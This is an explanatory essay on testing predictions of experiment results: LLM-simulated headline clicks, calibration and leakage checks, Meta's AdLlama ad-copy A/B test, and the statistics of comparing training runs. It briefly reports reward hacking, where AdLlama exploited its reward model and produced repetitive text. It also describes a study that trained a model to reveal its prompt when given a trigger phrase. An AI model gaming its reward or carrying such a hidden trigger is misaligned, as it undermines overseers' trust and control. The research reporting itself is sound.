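Suppose that in past tests, each 0.1-point increase in the predicted click rate corresponded to a 0.25-point increase in the real one. A simulated lift of 0.04 points then becomes a calibrated lift of 0.1 points.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, and this noise pulls the calibrated effect towards zero. Let V be the variance of the model's average answer among users with the same characteristics, and σ² the variance of the noise in a single answer. If the researchers average K answers and fit a straight line, they recover V/(V + σ²/K) of the effect. When σ² equals V, they recover half of the effect with one answer and 91% with ten.

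### The effect of a question headline

Persson and colleagues tried the method on the Upworthy archive, aiming to recover the average effect of a question headline on the click rate. They dropped the suspect tests and the packages with fewer than 100 impressions, then kept the two packages with the most impressions from each test. In 417 of these pairs, only one headline was a question.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, predicted the click rate of each headline ten times. The researchers calibrated its average predictions against human click rates, using a straight-line regression and two more flexible, "nonparametric" methods built from decision trees. The effects below are in percentage points:

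| Estimate | Effect of a question | Standard error | Share of human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human visitors | −0.116 | 0.024 | |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncalibrated | −0.045 | 0.012 | 39% |
| Straight-line calibration | −0.056 | 0.013 | 48% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 0.024 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 0.022 | 68% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but recovered only 39% of the human effect. Persson and colleagues write that nonparametric calibration "closes the gap", meaning that the remaining difference is within sampling error. For the random forest, that difference is 0.037 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.10, so the calibrated estimate could be exactly right or could miss more than half of the effect.

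The 417 tests also provide only one average effect to compare with the prediction. A standard error of 0.024 points across 417 pairs implies that the measured effects had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points (0.024 × √417). Chance error in a typical pair is about 0.3 points, so much of the variation is probably real, with some questions doing much better than others. A forecaster who predicted −0.116 points for every question headline would match the average exactly but could not help an editor choose between two questions.

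### What the falsification test can reject

Researchers can test surrogacy on past experiments. If it holds, the calibrated predictions should be right on average in each arm of an experiment that was not used for calibration. They subtract the predictions from the human outcomes and check whether the average error differs from zero by more than chance would explain. If it does, surrogacy is false, provided that the calibration function fits the data well.

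For Upworthy, Persson and colleagues calibrated on the earliest 80% of the question tests and checked the results on the remaining 84. The straight-line calibration was off by 0.20 points, or 3.8 standard errors, and failed. The random forest and the boosted trees were off by 0.08 and 0.07 points, in opposite directions, and passed. Those two errors are large compared with an effect of 0.116 points, but 84 tests were too few to distinguish them from zero. This version of the check also pooled the two arms, so a calibration can fail because of an error common to both, even though that error cancels out of the estimated effect. The check can also miss opposite errors in the two arms, which distort the estimate, because they can cancel when pooled.

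Passing on past tests cannot show that surrogacy will hold for a new kind of intervention. If all the past tests compared wordings and the next one compares a photograph with a video, nobody knows how wrong the calibrated prediction is until people have seen both. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to justify for novel treatments, which is where simulation would be most useful.

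### Tests to learn from and tests to keep back

Researchers need to check the calibration function on tests they did not use to fit it. Persson and colleagues used cross-fitting, in which they divided the tests into five groups and calibrated the predictions for each group on the other four. This makes good use of scarce data, but it uses later tests to calibrate predictions for earlier ones, which a real forecaster could not do.

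Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, split the archive by date instead. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on clicks from tests before October 2014, then scored it on 2,892 pairs of headlines from later tests. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy at picking the headline with the higher click rate from 53.7%, close to chance, to 86.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, got 72.1% without fine-tuning, little better than the 69.4% of a simple classifier based on word frequencies. People may be no better at this task. In a survey for *LOLA*, respondents' accuracy on pairs of headlines was not significantly above chance.

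The untuned Qwen model mistakenly favoured question headlines, which lower clicks. In one pair about Batman's mental health, both Qwen and Opus 5.5 chose the headline that ended in a question. That headline had a click rate of 0.27%, against 1.20% for the other.

The 86.5% applies only to fairly clear cases, because Jung and An used the most clearly separated pair from each test and left out the one-third of tests that had no significant difference. When the fine-tuned model had to pick the winner from all the headlines in a test, about four on average, it was right 46.1% of the time. Noise also limits this score, since the observed winner is often not the best headline.

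### Recall or prediction

These scores mean little if the models had already memorized the results of the headline tests. The archive has been public since 2021, so any recent model's training data may include it. Jung and An's date split kept the later results out of the fine-tuning data but could not remove them from Qwen's original training data. The untuned model's score of 53.7% is reassuring, since a model that could readily recall the results should have scored higher.

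A model can also benefit from leakage without having seen the raw data. Researchers have published papers showing, for example, that negative words raised Upworthy's click rates and positive words lowered them. A model that has learned these findings has an advantage on every test they apply to.

Persson and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini had memorised the headlines by giving it the first four words of 300 of them. Its completions had little in common with the originals, which suggests that it had not, but the check did not cover the click rates being predicted. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a more direct check. Claude Opus 4.7 reported recalling 14 of 180 papers, but when the researchers asked for the effect sizes, none of its answers came within 0.2 standard deviations of the original. Such checks can reveal leakage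 but can't rule it out, because a result that a model cannot recite may still influence its predictions.

A better remedy is to use results from after the model's training cutoff, when its training data end. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) tested a ChatGPT model with an April 2023 cutoff on data from the PSID, one of the surveys that LaLonde used. The data were released in October 2024 but come from the 2021 wave, so the protection depends on nobody having published the answers before the cutoff.

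*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) shows how the choice of date matters when testing models' forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The models recognised most of the trials and recalled many of their outcomes. Selecting trials by the date their results were posted could not exclude recall, because a trial's outcome may be known long before then. For outcomes dated after the models' training cutoffs, the best model still had an AUC of about 0.72, where 0.5 is guessing. The relevant date is the earliest one on which somebody could have written the result down. Even a test set that passes this check will become unsuitable for newer models trained on later data.

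Researchers can test a model's predictions against unpublished experiments without waiting for new results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments with 476 effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies that the model could not have seen. If the accuracy had come mainly from recall, the second figure should have been lower. The unpublished studies might have been easier to predict, which would hide some benefit from recall, but recall probably doesn't explain most of the accuracy. The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, also found high correlations for studies not published or posted by the training cutoff. The correlations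 were lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, each with many interventions.

Despite the high correlations, GPT-4's predicted effects in the surveys were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. GPT-4o-mini's prediction for Upworthy was less than half the human effect. The models and methods differ, but halving the Upworthy prediction to correct for the overestimate seen in the surveys would have made it less accurate. Under comparability, a correction from one setting can be applied to another only if the relationship between simulated and human responses is the same in both.

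A company can use its own unpublished A/B tests in the same way if it is sure that no blog post, talk or internal document has put the results into the model's training data. A sealed forecast removes this risk because it names the exact model and prompt and nobody can alter it once the test starts. However, the forecaster must wait for each new test, and it is too late to do this for Upworthy. Jung and An registered their main comparisons before running the models, which stopped them from choosing the most flattering ones afterwards. This is not a substitute for a sealed forecast, because the clicks were more than a decade old and the results could already have been in the training data.

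### Using predictions inside an A/B test

Persson and colleagues recommend using simulations to supplement human experiments, not replace them. But if the analysis of an A/B test uses a prediction, the result may no longer be a fair check on that prediction.

*Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (Benomar, Al Marjani et al., 2026) proposes a significance test that favours the predicted direction. An ordinary test at the 5% level allows a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in each direction. If a model predicts that B will win, the researchers might instead allow a 3.75% chance of a false win for B and 1.25% for A. This makes a real effect in the predicted direction easier to detect while keeping the total at 5%. But if the versions are equally good, the test will wrongly support the prediction three times as often as it wrongly contradicts it. A company may accept that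 when deciding on a launch, but it should not count the same result as evidence that the model predicts well.

*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses predictions to reduce noise instead. To estimate the average outcome under B in a test with equal arms, the method adds an adjusted prediction for each person in arm A and subtracts one for each person in arm B. Random assignment makes these terms cancel on average, so even poor predictions do not shift the estimate in large samples, and the result can still serve as ground truth. Good predictions narrow the confidence interval.

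### A headline is not a training change

Every Upworthy test changed a headline or another part of the package, and the forecaster could read both versions. Such tests can validate a predictor of how people respond to a given text, but not one of what a training change does to a model, because the forecaster would first have to predict how the retrained model would answer many different prompts.

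A predictor of human response could be useful once the new checkpoint has produced sample answers. Someone would have to calibrate it on people's reactions to chatbot answers, since clicking on a headline is different from deciding to keep using an assistant. It would also share the weakness of any short-term metric that stands in for a long-term one. An experiment to check a prediction about training itself needs arms with differently trained models.

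## An A/B test of a training method at Meta

In early 2024, Meta ran an experiment on Facebook with two differently trained language models in its Text Generation tool, which suggests other versions of an advertiser's ad copy. For ten weeks, some advertisers got suggestions from a model trained to imitate good ads, and others got them from AdLlama, which Meta had also trained on records of how often people clicked on past ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher for the advertisers with AdLlama. This is good evidence about the two models but weaker evidence about the training method, because Meta changed several things at once and compared only one checkpoint from each training recipe.

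### How Meta trained the two models

Both models came from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Meta trained the control, Imitation LLM v2, by supervised fine-tuning. Each training example paired an original ad with an improved rewrite, which the model learned to produce. People wrote some of the rewrites, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat wrote the others, given instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". According to Meta's researchers, the machine-written examples tended to be more creative but contained more invented details, while the human ones were often better but less varied.

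The control learned only to copy these rewrites, whether or not they would have attracted clicks. The researchers trained AdLlama with a method they call reinforcement learning with performance feedback. They first trained a reward model to score ad text by how well it is likely to perform. The data came from an older Facebook feature that let advertisers enter several versions of an ad's text themselves. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each, and formed about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in the body text. In each pair, they treated the text with the higher click rate as the winner.

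The reward model gives the two texts scores r₁ and r₂, which imply a probability:

chance that text 1 is the winner = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.28 gives 57%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed winners as probable as possible.

On pairs outside its training data, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time. Noise in the labels limits how high this accuracy could be. With a click rate of 3.1% and 2,000 impressions per text, the standard error of the difference between two texts is 0.55 percentage points, or 18% of the click rate. If the true differences were typically a quarter of that standard error, even a perfect predictor would pick the observed winner only 58% of the time. Texts with more impressions have less noise, so the actual limit was probably higher.

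The pairs may also mix the effect of the text with the effect of the audience. Facebook's delivery system looks for people likely to respond to each ad, so two versions can reach different people. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, warn that advertisers who compare ads on such platforms confuse the two effects. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how much the audiences differed in 181,890 A/B tests that advertisers ran at Meta. In 22% of their comparisons of audience characteristics, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. In tests that compared an ad with no ad, this happened in 0.16% of comparisons.

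Burtch and colleagues found no such imbalance in 20 tests whose two versions had identical settings for budget, targeting and placement. AdLlama's training pairs were similarly well matched. However, those 20 tests assigned users to versions at random, whereas the older feature automatically looked for the version that engaged people most. The reward model may therefore have learned partly from differences in who saw each ad. That would make it less useful for training AdLlama, but it would not bias the later A/B test, which measures AdLlama's performance regardless of what it had learned.

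In the second stage, AdLlama wrote new versions of ads and the researchers used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation to raise this quantity:

average of [r(x, y) − α × length(y)] − β × KL(AdLlama, reference model)

Here x is the prompt, y is AdLlama's text and r is the reward model's score. The second term penalises long texts, because training tended to make the texts longer. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises AdLlama for moving away from the reference model. It is the average, over AdLlama's texts, of the logarithm of the ratio between AdLlama's probability of writing the text and the reference model's. If that ratio were four for every text, the divergence would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The weights α and β set how much each penalty counts.

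The penalties did not fully prevent overoptimisation, or reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. After a certain number of training steps, the reward score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To deal with this, the researchers chose a checkpoint using a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements.

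The reward model's scores implied that AdLlama's text would attract more clicks, but the researchers reported no forecast of how many more. The scores don't easily convert into one, because a lead of 0.28 means a 57% chance of getting more clicks than the other text in a pair, whether the margin is 1% or 50%. The score is also least reliable for text from a model trained to raise it. The A/B test could therefore check only the predicted direction, which a random guess would get right half the time.

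### The result and its precision

The test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024 and covered 34,849 advertisers in the United States, who created about 640,000 ad variations. Meta randomised by advertiser, so everyone at a given account worked with the same model. The AdLlama arm had 17,217 advertisers and the control arm had 17,632. If Meta planned an even split, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2.6% of the time, which is only weak evidence of a fault in the randomisation. The arms did not differ significantly on any of 13 characteristics, including earlier click rates, budgets and industries.

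The main analysis was a regression of click-through rate that adjusted for each advertiser's earlier click rate and other characteristics. It estimated a relative gain of 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, with a p-value of 0.0296. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the estimate is 0.0651 with a standard error of 0.0299, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain of about 0.7% to 13.2%. AdLlama very probably did better than the control, but the interval includes both a trivial gain and one about twice the estimate. The estimate may also be too high because companies are more likely to publish successes, a bias known as the winner's curse.

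The estimate is less precise than a sample of nearly 35,000 advertisers might suggest because a few of them are enormous. Before the test, the average advertiser in the control arm had accumulated 16.5 million impressions, with a standard deviation of 144 million. The regression gives more weight to advertisers with more impressions. If impressions during the test were as concentrated as before it, a standard approximation suggests that each arm was only about as informative as 200 advertisers of equal size. In that case, the 6.7% mostly reflects the effect on large advertisers, and the effect on a small restaurant could be quite different. The regression controls for industry, budget and expertise but estimates a single effect for everyone.

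Other statistical models gave similar results. A Poisson regression put the gain at 6.8%, and a logistic regression put the increase in the odds of a click at 7.1%. The simplest comparison, total clicks divided by total impressions, gave a much larger gain of 13%, from 3.04% in the control arm to 3.44% in the AdLlama arm (p = 0.0046). Chance differences between the largest advertisers in each arm probably explain much of the gap between 13% and 6.7%, and the regression corrects for some of these differences. In separate regressions, clicks per advertiser rose significantly (p = 0.0023), but impressions showed no clear change. These checks all use the same ten weeks of data, so they are not replications, but they show that the result does not depend on one formula.

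The choice of standard error mattered more than the choice of model. One alternative method gave the same 6.7% but with a standard error of 0.0073, a quarter of the main one, which would narrow the interval to between 5% and 8%. That method assumes the same amount of extra noise for every advertiser. The researchers relied on the larger standard error, which allows some advertisers to be much less predictable than others.

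The advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8. The number of ads stayed about the same, so they used more variations per ad. This effect is much clearer statistically, at nearly six times its standard error. The researchers take it as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions better.

### From suggestions to clicks

AdLlama's suggestions reach the public only if an advertiser selects them, and advertisers can edit the text first. The test therefore measures the effect of offering advertisers a different model. If advertisers already rejected the control model's worst suggestions, a model that wrote fewer bad ones might save them time without changing the ads people saw. The researchers suggest a future reward model could weight the click rate of a text by the chance that an advertiser selects it.

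The extra variations may also have contributed to the gain in clicks. When an ad has several versions, Facebook can favour the ones that do well. The best of five texts is, on average, about 0.13 standard deviations better than the best of four from the same source. AdLlama could therefore raise the click rate a little just because advertisers use more texts. This is a real benefit for Meta, but it complicates testing a prediction that reinforcement learning would produce more persuasive text, because the click rate combines both effects.

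The researchers describe the gain in clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that depends on the extra visitors buying something. In the Facebook experiments that Gordon and colleagues studied, advertising raised page views much more than purchases.

Interference is another possible problem, because ads from both arms may have competed for the same viewers. Burtch and colleagues explain that Facebook holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad. An ad's chance of winning depends on its bid and on the viewer's predicted likelihood of responding. If AdLlama's text raises that prediction, its ads may win some of the viewers most likely to click, and ads in the control arm would then do worse than they would have without AdLlama. This is an inference from how the auction works, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect for this test.

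A made-up example shows how this could inflate the result. Suppose better text alone raises the click rate from 3.10% to 3.20%, and AdLlama's ads also draw keener viewers away from the control ads, which adds 0.05 points to AdLlama's rate and takes 0.05 points off the control rate. The test would show 3.25% against 3.05%, a gap of 0.20 points. If Meta gave AdLlama to everyone, there would be no control ads to draw viewers from, and the gain would be only 0.10 points. Impressions did not clearly change, which suggests that AdLlama's ads did not take over a large share of the ad space, but they could still have reached different people within a similar number of impressions.

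Liao, Kroer and colleagues (2024) study a related problem in Meta's ad market in *Interference Among First-Price Pacing Equilibria*. When an advertiser has one budget for both arms of a test, money spent in one arm is not available in the other. The AdLlama test avoided this because each advertiser belonged to a single arm. Competition between advertisers is harder to remove. Liao and colleagues group advertisers who compete for the same users into largely separate submarkets. Meta could give every advertiser in a submarket the same model, so that most competitors of an advertiser with AdLlama would also have it. The test would then have far fewer independent units, and the submarkets would still not be perfectly separate.

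### Method and data changed together

AdLlama was a bundled treatment, meaning that it changed several things at once, so the A/B test could measure only their combined effect. It differed from the control in its training algorithm and in the information it learned from. It also had a length penalty, further training and a checkpoint that the researchers had selected for quality. The researchers present the result as evidence that reinforcement learning is valuable in post-training, the stage that adapts a general model to particular tasks. But the click data might have helped just as much without reinforcement learning.

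An extra arm could have tested this. Meta could have fine-tuned a model to imitate the winning text from each of the 7 million pairs, which would use the click data without reinforcement learning. Another model could have learned by reinforcement from human ratings instead of clicks. The table gives invented click rates for the four combinations:

| Training method | Without click data | With click data |
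|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3.10% | 3.22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14% | 3.30% |

Here the total gain is 0.20 points, about what Meta found. Click data alone adds 0.12 points. Reinforcement learning adds 0.04 points without click data and 0.08 with it, so its effect depends on the data. Meta tested only the top-left and bottom-right combinations, so many other numbers in the remaining two cells would fit its result equally well.

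Filling in those cells would require roughly eleven times as many advertisers per arm. The standard error in Meta's test was about 0.09 points, and detecting a difference of 0.08 points 80% of the time requires a standard error of about 0.03. An easier option is to change one ingredient at a time in offline evaluations and run the A/B test only on the full package, although an offline score may not predict clicks.

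### Checkpoint effect and recipe effect

Even if Meta had changed only one ingredient, it would still have compared one AdLlama checkpoint with one control checkpoint. The difference between those two is the checkpoint effect. The recipe effect is the average difference Meta would find if it trained both models many times with different random choices, such as the order of the data. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues make the same distinction between a model "artifact" and the "procedure" that created it for the language model BERT.

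Let θ be the recipe effect. Each training run produces a checkpoint that is somewhat better or worse than its recipe's average, by an amount u. The checkpoint effect is then θ + u(B) − u(A), and an A/B test estimates it with a chance error e:

estimate = θ + u(B) − u(A) + e

Let σ(run) be the standard deviation of u, the same for both recipes, and let s be the standard error from the A/B test. If the three errors are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the estimate around the recipe effect is

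2σ²(run) + s²

The first term has a factor of 2 because each arm has its own training run. Adding users shrinks s² but not σ²(run), because every user in an arm gets the same checkpoint. With k runs per arm, the variance falls to 2σ²(run)/k + s².

Suppose the outcome is the percentage of tasks that users complete, σ(run) is 1 percentage point and s is 0.3. A spread of 1 point is plausible for some measures: in *MLToolBench* (2026), the success rates of repeated reinforcement-learning runs had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. With one run per arm, the standard error for the recipe effect is √(2 + 0.09), or about 1.45 points, nearly five times the figure that the A/B test would report. The next table shows how it changes with more runs and more users:

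| Training runs per arm | s = 0.3 | Four times the users, s = 0.15 | Unlimited users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

Using five training runs per arm halves the error, even with the same total number of users, whereas quadrupling the number of users for a single pair of checkpoints barely reduces it.

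An analyst who treats s as the error in the recipe effect will often find differences between recipes that don't exist. Even if the two recipes are equally good, the two checkpoints will differ, and an A/B test with s = 0.3 will find a statistically significant difference about 68% of the time. With four times as many users, that rises to 84%. The difference between the checkpoints is real, but the analyst would be wrong to attribute it to the recipes.

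Psychologists face a similar problem when many people respond to a small set of stimuli, such as pictures or sentences. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that adding participants typically raises the chance of detecting an effect only up to a ceiling, which may be low if there are few stimuli. In the example above, where the true recipe effect is 2 points and each arm has one run, an analyst using the correct standard error would detect the effect only 29% of the time, even with unlimited users.

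In practice the analyst couldn't calculate that standard error from the test, because one run per arm gives no information about σ(run). Medical researchers know this problem from trials that assign whole hospitals or schools. *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design* (Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues, 2023) criticises a trial of a depression treatment in Thailand that had one hospital in each condition, with 41 participants per hospital. The degrees of freedom, which measure how much information is available for estimating the variation between hospitals, were 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so any difference could have come from the treatment or from the hospitals. Meta's test was better in that it assigned advertisers to checkpoints at random, which makes its estimate of the checkpoint effect valid, and the zero degrees of freedom apply only to the recipe effect.

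### Testing several runs at once

A company with five checkpoints per recipe could assign each user at random to one of the ten, average the outcome for each checkpoint, and compare one recipe's five averages with the other's. In the example, each checkpoint would have a fifth of its arm's users, and the chance error in its average would have a variance of 0.225. The averages within an arm would therefore have a variance of 1 + 0.225 = 1.225, and the difference between the arms would have a variance of 2 × 1.225/5 = 0.49. This gives a standard error of 0.7, the same as in the table. The analyst needs only the ten averages, because their spread reflects both kinds of error. With 8 degrees of freedom, the 95% interval would extend 2.31 standard errors, or 1.6 points, on either side of the estimate.

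The number of runs needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, gives a formula for the number of training runs needed to detect a given gap 80% of the time. Adapted to the example with s fixed at 0.3, the formula gives 5 runs per arm for a recipe effect of 2 points and 54 for an effect of 1 point. Noise from users is the larger obstacle to detecting the smaller effect, because 16 runs per arm would be enough if s were negligible. These figures assume that the developer already knows σ(run). A developer who doesn't would need a few more runs.

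The variation between runs can also differ between recipes. The two recipes in *PRIOR* (2026) had standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08 points, although each figure comes from only three runs. When the variances differ, the developer should replace 2σ²(run) with their sum and give more of the training budget to the less stable recipe.

Pairing can reduce the error without more runs. If a developer applies both recipes to the same starting checkpoint, any quirks of that checkpoint affect both arms and partly cancel. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance becomes 2σ²(run)(1 − ρ)/k + s². When ρ is 0.5, a single pair in the example has a standard error of 1.04 points instead of 1.45. But if every pair starts from the same checkpoint, the result may not hold for another one. Sellam and colleagues avoided this by applying a method for reducing gender bias to 25 BERT models they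 had trained separately, and comparing each model before and after.

In another comparison, Sellam and colleagues showed that leaving out a source of error can lower the p-value. They compared that method with training BERT from scratch on the modified data, again with 25 runs of each. The difference in bias had a p-value of 0.005 when they allowed only for variation between runs, 0.053 when they allowed only for the limited number of test examples, and 0.132 when they allowed for both.

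Even small variation between training runs would make AdLlama's recipe effect uncertain. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the 95% interval for the recipe effect excludes zero only if the total standard error is below 0.0332. The A/B test already accounts for 0.0299, so σ(run) can be at most about 0.010. If retraining typically changed the click rate by more than 1% of its value, or about 0.03 percentage points, the data would be consistent with no recipe effect. With a σ(run) of 3%, the interval would run from about −4% to 18%. Nobody outside Meta knows the true σ(run). It could be well under 1%, since human advertisers filter the suggestions and both models write plausible ads. The 6.7% is still the best single estimate of the recipe effect, but its p-value does not measure how often a retrained AdLlama would outperform the other model.

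### When the checkpoint effect is enough

To decide whether to launch AdLlama, Meta needed only the checkpoint effect, because it could serve the exact weights it had tested. If AdLlama was better because of a lucky training run, advertisers would still benefit for as long as Meta kept the checkpoint. A company can also take advantage of the variation between training runs by training several checkpoints and launching the best, provided it measures the winner again on new users.

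The recipe effect matters once someone retrains the model, even if only for a monthly refresh with recent data. Two Google papers from 2022 describe problems with retraining in the company's ads and recommendation systems. *On the Factory Floor* reports that training the same ads model twice, with the same data and settings, can produce very different metrics. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* warns that a model can look good in an experiment and then do badly after engineers retrain it for production. In such a case, the A/B test may have been sound, but it tested a different checkpoint from the one the company launched.

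The same distinction determines which forecasts can be scored against Meta's result. A forecaster who read sample ads from both checkpoints and predicted a 5% gain in clicks could compare that prediction with the measured 6.7%, allowing for a standard error of about 3 points. The margin would have to be wider for a forecaster who saw only the two training recipes, and Meta's test can't show how much wider.

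## Retraining experiments that test the training change itself

A developer can measure a recipe effect without any users by training some models with the change and some without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing their scores. The unit of such an experiment is the training run, so each extra observation requires training another model. Researchers therefore work mostly with small models, and the value of their findings depends on how well results from small models predict those from large ones.

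### Twenty-five corpora at fourteen sizes

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts for pretraining data, the large body of text from which a language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one). They compared 25 corpora, or bodies of text. Some were well-known collections of web pages, and others were variants, such as a corpus without its computer code or one cut down by a quality filter. For each corpus they trained models at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with three random seeds at each size, for a total of 1,050 models. All were scheduled to train on 100 tokens per parameter, but below 1 billion parameters the runs with the additional seeds stopped early to save money.

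The ground truth for each corpus was the average accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models trained on it, measured on ten multiple-choice benchmarks over three full runs. The simplest forecasting method was to rank the corpora by the scores of one small model each, on the assumption that the order would hold at the larger size. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 corpora for which the forecast correctly predicts the better corpus. With 150-million-parameter models, it was about 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

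The amount of computation in a training run is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. If tokens scale in proportion to parameters, a 150-million-parameter run takes about 2% of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run, so testing all 25 corpora at the small size takes about half as much computation as one large run.

Magnusson and colleagues also tried scaling laws, which fit a curve to models of several sizes and extend it to the target size. Their standard version has two steps:

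loss = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(loss − L₀))) + b

Here C is the amount of computation, loss measures how badly the model predicts the benchmark's answers, and the other letters are constants fitted to the small models. None of the eight versions tested chose better corpora than ranking them at a single model size with the same amount of computation. The standard version's predictions of the large models' accuracy were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, and an error of that size can easily reverse the order of two similar corpora.

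Some benchmarks were much easier to forecast than others:

| Benchmark | How well small models forecast the better corpus |
|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | Well, with about 100,000 times less computation than the target |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Well, with much less computation than HellaSwag needed |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage) | Poorly up to a certain amount of computation, then steadily better |
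| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | No better than chance until the 1-billion-parameter runs themselves |
| HumanEval and MBPP (writing code) | Near chance from accuracy, about 80% from answer probabilities |
| Two mathematics benchmarks | Near chance from either |

The answer probabilities help because accuracy only measures whether the model ranked the right answer first. If better data raises the probability a small model gives the right answer from 5% to 15%, the model may still get the question wrong, but the probability shows the improvement. With this measure, forecasts for MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the two coding benchmarks were more than 80% accurate using 0.01% of the target model's computation. The researchers picked the version of the measure that worked best on these corpora, so it may do slightly worse on new ones.

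The 80% figure is also less certain than 300 pairs might suggest, because the pairs reuse the same 25 corpora, several of which are mixtures or filtered versions of each other. The ground truth has some noise too. For some corpora, scores on a single benchmark varied between 1-billion-parameter runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. With three runs per corpus and a standard deviation of 2 points for both corpora, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of √(4/3 + 4/3), or about 1.6 points, so chance partly decides the winner of a close pair.

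### How much training runs vary

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured variation between runs at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They had ten runs at each size, which differed only in their starting weights and the order and grouping of the data. Average accuracy was mostly consistent. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, stood out as having unusual accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss.

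The models' individual answers varied much more. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of four-option questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. A few runs may therefore be enough to check a prediction about average accuracy, but checking a prediction about the answer to a single question takes many more.

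Giving both arms the same data order removes little of this noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied between runs, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which remained large when the data order was fixed.

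Fine-tuning has the same problem. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared recipes by their scores on 1,000 questions, which implies a margin of about ±3.4 points from the choice of questions. Repeating one recipe with different seeds showed that the variation between runs was about twice as large. The paper concludes that its earlier comparisons reported differences too small for the experiments to detect.

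*ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web pages for pretraining, and the difference between their results is larger than the noise. With five runs each at 400 million parameters, the average benchmark scores were 0.1539 and 0.1416. The gap of 0.0123 has a standard error of 0.0024, and every run with the better method scored higher than every run with the other.

Because of the cost, researchers commonly repeat runs only at their smallest size, as *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did. Its experiments at 3 billion parameters used about 1.07 trillion tokens, mostly with one run per recipe. The researchers ran the most important comparison with three seeds. The main effect kept its direction and size, but a secondary gain in recalling text word for word appeared in only two of the three. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating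 the variation between large runs from the spread of scores among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes less compute than repeating the run. However, those checkpoints share their starting weights and almost all of their data, so their scores may be closer together than those of separate runs.

### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, reduced the compute needed per experiment by running ten experiments in a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, and the experiments together changed 1.8% of those tokens. One experiment added benchmark questions with their answers, another added facts about invented people and places, and a third trained the model to reveal its prompt when given a trigger phrase. Adding benchmark questions four times raised the model's accuracy on them by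 about 1 percentage point, and adding them 144 times raised it by 19 points. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same broad conclusions.

This design needs the no-interference assumption from A/B testing, with experiments in place of users. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution regardless of which others are in the run. Nobody could check this by brute force, because for each experiment there are 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of the other nine.

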